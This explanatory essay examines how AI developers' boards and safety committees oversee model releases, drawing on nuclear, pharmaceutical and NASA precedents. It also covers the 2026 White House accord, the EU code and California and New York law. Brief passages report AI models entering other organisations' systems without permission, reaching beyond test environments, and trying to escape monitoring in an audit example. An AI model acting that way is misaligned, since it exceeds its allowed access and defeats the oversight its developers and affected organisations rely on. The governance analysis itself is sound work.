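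Civilian nuclear plants in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order them to shut down. The NRC's quality-assurance rules require the staff who check work at a plant to have the authority and freedom to identify problems. These staff are company employees, but they must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when either conflicts with safety. A welding inspector, for example, should not have to answer to a manager who will miss a deadline if the inspector rejects the weld.

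Plants also have safety review boards, usually one on site and one at company level. The on-site board consists largely of the plant's managers and advises the plant manager. The company board often includes outside experts and advises the senior executive in charge of nuclear operations. For many years, the NRC's model licence conditions let the plant manager reject the on-site board's advice, but the board then had to notify a vice-president and the company board in writing within 24 hours. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be for the SAG itself to tell the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when the chief executive overruled it.

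All these layers can still fail together. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February. The owner later accepted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections. The plant had quality-assurance staff and review boards, but they relied on much of the same poor information.

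### Criticism addressed to the chief executive

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching the work and interviewing employees. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

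INPO delivers its findings to the company's chief executive in person. At an annual meeting with their peers, chief executives also learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade there is embarrassing. A poor grade can also raise the company's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. INPO cannot close a plant and does not publish its reports.

This is probably the best example of involving a chief executive in safety without having her review it. She does not lead the evaluation, choose the team or approve the grade, so she has little opportunity to soften the findings, but she is still accountable for acting on them.

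INPO's influence has limits, as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had already criticised the plant repeatedly, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not solved the problem. Early in 1988, while the plant was still closed, INPO blamed the company's senior management. The company's president resigned and its chief executive retired soon afterwards. INPO's private criticism seems to have been much more effective once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

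A version of INPO for AI might send evaluators to watch how a developer tests its models and handles warnings from staff. The evaluators would report to the chief executive in front of the directors, so that she could not hide a poor grade from them. The assessors OpenAI began admitting in November 2026 could become the start of a similar system, although INPO evaluates a whole industry and can compare companies.

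Competition would make this harder for AI developers. When INPO began, most electricity companies served their own regions and did not compete for customers, so they risked little by sharing their mistakes. They also knew that a serious accident at one plant could close the others. AI developers share some of that concern, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and a rival could use a leaked grade to its advantage.

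### Four powers over a model release

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a new agent on a Tuesday. On the Friday before, an outside tester reports that the agent sometimes posts users' passwords on public websites. Nobody yet knows how often this happens or why. A safety committee might have any of four powers over the release.

| Power | What happens to the release | How the chief executive might still get her way |
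|---|---|---|
| Veto | The company cannot release the agent without the committee's consent | Persuade the committee that the problem is minor, or describe the release as a limited test that needs no consent |
| Delay | The committee postpones the release for a fixed time while testers investigate | Wait until the time runs out |
| Reversal | The agent goes out on Tuesday, and the committee can withdraw it later | Release first, when withdrawal will upset customers |
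| Duty to explain | The chief executive may release the agent, but must first tell the committee in writing why she rejected the warning | Write a vague explanation |

A veto gives the most protection if the company must ask for consent. The "third key" proposed for the shuttle would have worked this way, and the SSC's power to halt releases comes close. But committee members share the blame when a useful product arrives late, and they may be reluctant to refuse outright when the evidence is uncertain, as it is on Friday.

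A power to delay suits uncertain evidence better. In the earlier invented example, a model had a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Suppose this is the chance that it has a hidden flaw that would certainly cause the accident. Delaying the release long enough to remove any such flaw costs $400 million. A short delay for one more test costs $50 million. If the flaw exists, the test has an 80% chance of finding it, and it never gives a false alarm.

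The company would need the $400 million delay only 1.6% of the time (0.02 × 0.8), at an average cost of about $6 million. The test would miss a real flaw 0.4% of the time, leaving $200 million of expected harm. The total expected cost is about $256 million, compared with $400 million for the long delay and $1 billion for releasing the model at once. The company would bear a tenth of the harm, so its expected cost would be about $76 million with the test and $100 million if it released the model at once. Even a company that cared only about its own losses should agree to the short delay. If the delays that Zico Kolter described in court were short, this might explain why OpenAI did not resist them.

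A power to reverse the release would come too late, because withdrawing the agent on Wednesday would not make the passwords it posted on Tuesday secret again. Reversal works better against harm that builds up slowly, such as a chatbot's effect on users' mental health, if the company runs the model on its own computers. Once outsiders have a copy, nobody can reliably withdraw it. A reactor is easier to stop because its operators can shut it down and its fuel stays in place.

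A duty to explain can't stop anything by itself, but it can change a decision. A chief executive who has to write down why posting passwords is an acceptable risk may decide that it isn't. The duty is most useful when the reader has a stronger power. A chief executive has a reason to be specific when writing to a committee that can delay the release on Monday, but not when the letter will only be filed.

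A developer could combine these powers. An objection from its internal reviewers would automatically postpone a release by a few days, during which the chief executive would have to answer it in writing. The committee would then decide whether to allow the release, and it alone could approve an exception to the company's safety framework. The chief executive could still stop or withdraw a model immediately on her own authority, because the delay would apply only to decisions to go ahead.

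### What AI lacks

Drug companies and nuclear operators take reviewers seriously partly because these companies must later convince a regulator. Pfizer needed the FDA's approval, and Philadelphia Electric could not restart Peach Bottom until the NRC agreed. A frontier AI developer does not need a comparable licence to release a model, so its safety committee needs more formal power than a data monitoring committee to have the same effect.

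The older fields also have better evidence about danger. The monitors of the torcetrapib trial could compare thousands of patients taking the drug with thousands of similar patients who were not. No safety committee can make such a comparison for a model release, because it cannot observe the world both with and without the release.

A record without accidents is informative only if it is long. After n attempts without an accident, the chance of an accident on each attempt is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The Navy's 5,500 reactor-years suggest a chance below about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. If a developer had released 20 major models without a catastrophe, it could rule out only a chance above about 14% per release. This also assumes that the next model will be much like the last 20, but developers are trying to make it more capable.

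Because good evidence is lacking, it matters who has to prove what. Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, but the Board thought managers should have had to show that it was safe. If an AI developer's committee can stop a release only by demonstrating a danger, it will often fail because the science is immature. Requiring the company to demonstrate safety would mean that the same uncertainty delays some harmless and useful models.

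NASA is in one respect a closer parallel to an AI developer than a drug company or a nuclear operator is, because it needed no outside regulator's permission to launch a shuttle. It could therefore accept advice about independent reviewers and then carry out only part of it. It did this after Challenger, and 17 years later the Columbia Board found many of the same weaknesses. An AI developer can likewise give its safety committee a veto and later weaken that veto by cutting the committee's staff or narrowing the range of decisions that need its consent, unless someone outside the company has the power to object.

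## Who appoints and removes the overseers

A developer can weaken a safety committee by changing its members, even if the committee's powers stay the same. Suppose a committee chair's term ends in March, and in February she has to decide whether to delay a launch. The chief executive is not on the committee and cannot tell her how to vote, but he sits on the board that will decide whether to reappoint her, and he may have suggested her in the first place. This may not affect her decision, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

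A chief executive can also influence a committee before it makes any decisions, by helping to choose members who already share his views. He then has no need to pressure them.

### What happens when chief executives help to choose directors

*CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) studied appointments at Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. Companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or which had no such committee, appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as business ties to the company. Share prices also reacted less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had taken part in the choice, apparently because investors doubted that the director would be independent in practice.

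Stock exchange rules have since taken director nominations away from chief executives at most listed companies, but controlled companies are exempt. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it is a controlled company, so it is allowed to use the exemption, as are Meta and SpaceX. A chief executive at any company can still recommend candidates informally.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures this influence by the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office, whom it calls "co-opted". Across about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010, a little under half of directors were co-opted on average. Boards with a higher share were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results, and paid chief executives more without tying pay more closely to performance. The share of directors who were both independent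 and not co-opted predicted a board's behaviour better than the usual measure, which counts all independent directors. On a board of nine with seven independent directors, five of whom arrived after the chief executive, the usual measure is 78% and the stricter one is 22%.

The timing of a director's appointment does not prove loyalty to the chief executive. Successful chief executives stay longer, so more directors join during their tenure, although Coles and colleagues controlled for length of service. Their results also concern pay and dismissal, and a director who approves a generous bonus might still be strict about a dangerous product.

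In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. These analysts counted as independent under the rules, but their published recommendations showed what they had thought of the company before they were appointed. Some 82% of their recommendations had been to buy the shares, compared with 57% for other analysts, and their forecasting records were relatively poor. Companies that appointed them were more likely to have managers on the nominating committee. Few directors are former analysts, so the result may not apply widely, but it shows how a company can meet every formal test of independence and still appoint directors who already favor it.

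By the timing measure, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) looks heavily co-opted. If the public record of its membership is correct, four of its five members joined the board after Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019. The exception is Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. However, the measure counts a friend of Altman's the same as Paul Christiano, who joined while publicly declining to endorse OpenAI's safety practices. It is even less useful at Anthropic, where the chief executive is a founder and so every outside director arrived after him. Who made the appointments matters more there.

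### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. At the time, the non-profit's board controlled the whole company, and no shareholder could overrule it. Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

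Board appointments had already shaped the conflict. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the rest of the board had not agreed on replacements. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer clearly friendly to Altman. In October, Altman objected to a research paper Toner had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner has said that Altman then misled other directors to try to get her off the board.

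Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Within two days she was working for Altman's return, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

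Investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and offered jobs to OpenAI staff who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

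On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman agreed to an investigation and did not immediately regain his board seat.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted in haste, without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

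Taylor and Summers oversaw this investigation after joining a board formed as part of the deal for Altman's return, so the investigation was not fully independent of the outcome. But a statement Shear wrote during the crisis supports its conclusion about safety. He said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The old board had hired Shear, and he had little reason to protect Altman.

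### Was the board powerless or badly prepared?

One reading is that the directors never had real power. They had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company could not operate without its staff, who could leave, or Microsoft's computers, which Microsoft could withdraw. In *The Economist* in 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from this episode that an AI company's own governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Stokel-Walker similarly thinks the episode showed that oversight mechanisms may be much weaker than they appear.

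The other reading is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. They did not prepare Microsoft for their decision, had no successor who would stand by it, and would not explain it. Employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew, with no way to check the accusation against him. The board might have kept more employees on its side if it had commissioned an inquiry first and published examples of the alleged conduct.

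There is evidence for both. Better preparation would not have removed the employees' financial interest in the share sale, but the lack of explanation clearly weakened the board's position. The case is weaker evidence about safety oversight, because the directors tried to remove a popular leader rather than delay a model. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI complied when the SSC later asked it to delay two models. Employees are less likely to revolt over a three-week delay than over the loss of their chief executive. But if a chief executive refused to accept the delay, the directors might have to consider dismissal again, and people at OpenAI know that the 2023 dismissal was reversed.

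### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic had already designed a different way to appoint directors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. It created the trust because, as it argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

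The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share gives the trust no vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. The other special share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public.

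According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among holders of Class A, the ordinary voting shares. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Anthropic has put 846.8 million other shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will control most general votes while owning about 2% of the company.

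Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of seven founders and cannot direct the Class F share alone. If all seven are still members, he needs three others to agree. The other founders include his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that own shares have permanently given him their votes. Those votes matter little while the founders agree, but they would count in a deadlock, when the Class F share has to follow the Class A vote.

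The trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, but it went without one for several months in 2026 because one of its seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive decided tied votes as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Amodei's side would have won if the board had split evenly.

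Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive does not formally decide whether to keep them. In October, four of the five seats were held by the health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth was empty. None is known mainly for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That seems a fair description of its members, though trustees can choose directors who know how to test models without having that skill themselves.

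### Can the founders override the trust?

In 2023, a supermajority of shareholders could change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without its consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a "failsafe" for investors against the trustees. The trustees could also agree changes with shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that investors might be able to override the trustees and that Anthropic had published little about how the arrangement worked.

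Anthropic's listing in November 2026 addressed part of that criticism. The company filed the agreements governing the trust and the founders' company with its prospectus, so investors and critics can now read them. Amazon and Google, the large business partners most likely to benefit from faster releases, mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

But the founders now have more say in whether the trust ends. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one co-founder can therefore prevent Amodei or outside shareholders from dissolving the trust.

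Mowshowitz claims that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus makes this plausible, because it creates Class E shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on "certain limited matters". But the founders may not need the employees in every case. If the Class F share counted towards the majority NPR describes, seven founders voting together could supply that majority themselves. Requiring a separate employee vote would make the trust considerably harder to overrule, though how much harder depends on the detailed terms of the trust agreement.

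Mowshowitz also says that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The prospectus only partly supports this. When the Class F share lapses, the trust will still choose four directors and will no longer face a founders' bloc. But its own share carries no general votes, so Class A shareholders would then elect the other three directors and decide most other matters. This would leave the trust more exposed to investors who want faster growth.

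The founders also can't easily use their 50.1% to abolish the trust's share by changing the company's charter. Delaware law normally requires directors to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust chooses most of the directors. Before the listing, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock also required the trust's consent, as loops points out.

### What Frazier and Tallarita think of it

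Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". But he called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Frazier thinks this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

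He also said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, but they cannot refuse a release. If executives planned to release a model on Friday, the trust would have to persuade its directors to intervene, or replace them, before then. The company's release procedure requires a board vote in only some cases, so the trust's right to appoint directors is more useful for changing policy over months than for stopping a launch within days.

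Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, worries more about what would happen after the trust's directors said no. He told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for extra tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights. That would resemble what happened at OpenAI, except that Anthropic's employees have a formal vote as well as the power to leave.

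They have a financial reason to use it. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, about $44 million each on average. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Tallarita expects private investors to pressure the company too if safety decisions reduce its value.

Employees might also protect the trust, since some joined Anthropic because of its mission and could refuse to help the founders dissolve it. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they leave for a rival, so they could no longer vote on the trust's future. This rule keeps competitors' staff from influencing Anthropic, but it also takes the vote from employees who resign in protest and continue safety work at a rival.

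Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Founders who control the general votes can keep that promise even when shareholders are impatient. This is the best argument for founder control, and it may matter if investors want a launch that Amodei thinks is dangerous. But founder control gives the public no protection when Amodei wants to launch and the other directors do not.

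### Meta, SpaceX and the OpenAI Foundation

At Meta and SpaceX, one person can choose the directors. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting rights at Meta, as The Next Web notes in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. His shares give him about three-fifths of the votes, and he is both chief executive and chairman. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes from outside shareholders reportedly supported a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed because of Zuckerberg's votes.

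Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. He controls most of the votes. Only the holders of special shares can remove him, and he controls most of those shares too. If SpaceX created an independent safety committee for xAI's models, Musk could replace its members at the next election of directors.

Dual-class shares are common in technology, but they do not always protect the chief executive. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of the votes. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has to keep their confidence and cannot vote directors off the board himself. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. This favours founder control from an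 investor's point of view, but share prices reflect little of the harm a company causes to other people.

OpenAI has no founder with comparable voting power. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the business, whatever its investors want. If OpenAI Group's directors ignored an order from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation could replace them, and the new directors could dismiss Altman.

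The weakness is that the Foundation's directors, including Altman, choose their own successors. The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, but most of its own directors also sit on that board, so many would have to remove themselves. Altman cannot replace the SSC's members by himself, whereas Musk or Zuckerberg could replace the members of a similar committee. But if he persuaded enough colleagues, the board could move a troublesome member off the committee, and the attorneys general might not learn of it in advance.

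Public benefit corporation status does little to change who wins such a dispute, though it gives directors a better legal defence for refusing a profitable course of action. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors, who had no such status, would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's high offer for the company even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation can still lose their seats if the people who elect them disagree with a refusal.

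### Outlasting a refusal

If a company's committee of directors refuses to approve a model that the chief executive wants to release, the committee's legal power to halt the release matters most in the first weeks. Over a year, the outcome depends more on whether the chief executive can replace the committee's members before they can remove him.

| Company | Who can replace the directors who refused | How the chief executive might outlast them |
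|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Persuade a majority of the directors, or rely on support from staff and investors |
| Anthropic | The trust for four directors, the founders' share for three | Persuade every other co-founder, then win the vote needed to dissolve the trust |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Elect more sympathetic directors |
| SpaceX | Musk, through his votes | Elect more sympathetic directors, while his special shares protect his own position |

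Anthropic's arrangement gives directors the best formal protection of the four, if the trust fills its seats and the founders do not unite against it. The directors the trust appoints could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could still keep him on the board, but to reinstate him as chief executive they would need the support of at least one of those directors or would have to dissolve the trust.

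Amodei could also keep his job without changing any votes if most of Anthropic's staff threatened to leave with him, and no share class prevents such a threat. The trust's directors would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's were in 2023 if they had already agreed on a successor, kept written evidence for their decision and decided how to explain it to the staff.

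## What governments and outside auditors ask of boards

No American statute requires a frontier AI developer to have a safety committee of independent directors, but OpenAI has agreed with two attorneys general to keep one. The closest equivalent for other developers is an unenforceable promise that six companies made at the White House in September 2026. The European Union and California have binding laws, but these leave companies more freedom over who sits on and leads a safety committee.

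### Four commitments at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman, and Microsoft did not sign.

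The accord is two pages long, and one page is signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should set up. The operative words come from Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

- Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They watch for dangers such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
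- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording about hacking follows several incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

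The last commitment matters most for a CEO-led committee, because it gives directors sources of information other than the chief executive. If a monitor failed, the internal team could tell them directly. But none of the four commitments mentions approving or delaying a release. A committee that has to ensure the company fixes a problem arguably needs the power to hold a model back until it does, though a company could also read that duty as requiring only progress reports.

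### Could a chief executive sit on the committee?

The four commitments do not define "independent". In American corporate practice, an independent committee is usually one made up entirely of independent directors, and no stock exchange counts a serving chief executive as independent. Under that definition, neither Dario Amodei nor Elon Musk could sit on or chair his company's committee.

A company could argue for a looser reading, in which a committee is independent if it is separate from management and most of its members are outsiders, which would allow the chief executive a seat. Mark Zuckerberg's explanation of the accord was looser still. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), he said companies had agreed that their boards would independently review the auditors' reports. This makes independence a matter of how directors carry out the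 review, and Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board.

The stricter reading is more natural, and a company that put its chief executive on the committee would struggle to defend that choice in public. But even the stricter reading does not settle which business ties disqualify a director. It is unclear, for example, whether his firm's large leasing deals would disqualify SpaceX's Antonio Gracias. The commitments also don't specify who appoints the committee, so Musk or Zuckerberg could stay off it and still use his votes to decide who serves on it.

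### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

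The promise about directors is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The order of these dates could weaken the committee. A company must hire its auditor a month before the committee is due to meet, so executives will probably choose the auditor if the company has no such committee yet. The auditor will also start work before the company is required to have standards to audit against. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so many committees may first meet without any outside findings. A committee could partly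 correct this by treating the executives' choice of auditor as temporary and making its own appointment later in the year.

### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts when a company misleads its customers.

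If a signatory still had no committee in February, it would probably face bad publicity and a difficult conversation with the White House. Falsely claiming to have one would be riskier. A listed company that told investors an independent committee had reviewed its audits, when no such committee had met, could be sued for misleading them.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" those models create. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act for any such model they offer in Europe.

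The safety chapter asks companies to divide responsibility for risk among different people. A committee of the board, or another "suitable independent body", oversees the whole process. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors them. Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, check the system and report to the committee or body that oversees it.

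A CEO-led committee could manage risk under this scheme, but it would be poorly suited to serve as the overseeing body, because the code assigns oversight to people whose role is to supervise executives. The chief executive could not convincingly act as the separate monitor either, since he or she is also responsible for research and products. The code is the clearest official statement that the person who runs the business should not also oversee its risks. But it lets companies adapt the scheme to their own structure, and it has no detailed test of independence like the one for audit committees.

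A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so the board of OpenAI Ireland may find it harder to oppose Altman than the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

### California and New York

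California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their "internal governance practices". The law does not specify what those practices should be, so a company could comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone.

However, the company must then follow what it has written. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This offers a way to enforce the White House accord. If a company put the independent committee into its California framework, abolishing or ignoring the committee could breach state law. But a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible.

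SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Directors and officers both receive employees' anonymous reports each quarter, except for any report that accuses them of wrongdoing. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that an employee who thinks a model is dangerous, but doesn't accuse the chief executive of wrongdoing, can reach the directors without the chief executive also seeing the report.

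New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, the state amended it to follow California's law closely. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require a board safety committee and, unlike California's law, does not provide a channel from employees to directors.

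### What an outside auditor can tell a committee

Suppose a developer requires its monitoring software to catch at least 95% of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment. Its managers report that the software meets this standard. An outside auditor then runs 1,000 attempts, and the software catches 920. The directors now know that the managers' report was wrong, and they probably would not have learned this from anyone who worked for the chief executive.

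If the software had caught 962 attempts, the auditor would have reported that the control was working, even though 38 would still have succeeded. Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company meets a standard that is much too low. The committee has to judge whether the standard itself is acceptable, so even with an auditor's report it needs directors who understand the subject.

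The value of the report also depends on how the company arranged the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable result that customers mistook for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her criticism is sound. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) also notes that the accord names no auditors.

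Other industries have answered the question of who controls the examiner in different ways:

| Examiner | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed company's accounts | The audit committee | The company, on the committee's terms | The committee, and shareholders in a published opinion |
| Monitors of a clinical trial | Usually the drug company | The drug company | The drug company; the regulator can ask for records afterwards |
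| Pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment | The researchers and regulator, at random | A central fund | The regulator |
| AI auditor under the White House accord | The developer | Not specified, but presumably the developer | The board committee |

The accord is strongest on who receives the findings and weakest on who chooses the auditor. Who chose the auditor was one of the main things the Gujarat experiment changed.

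The difference would show if an auditor found a serious security flaw and the chief executive disputed it. Desai worries that developers will press auditors to soften or narrow such findings. In accounting, the audit committee settles such disagreements. The AI committee is supposed to see that the company fixes problems, but by the time a finding reaches it, the auditor and the executives may have agreed that there is no problem. A simple remedy would be a contract that requires the auditor to send her first draft to the committee and management at the same time.

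Few people have all the skills needed to audit an AI system. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to test controls and weigh evidence, but neither skill alone is enough for every part of the system. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests.

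An auditor also cannot make a company act. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. The tools she listed include standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A board committee could supply the last of these inside the company if it had the power to stop a release, but not if it only received reports.

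### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that would write some of the missing standards. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports that the new body would test advanced models before release.

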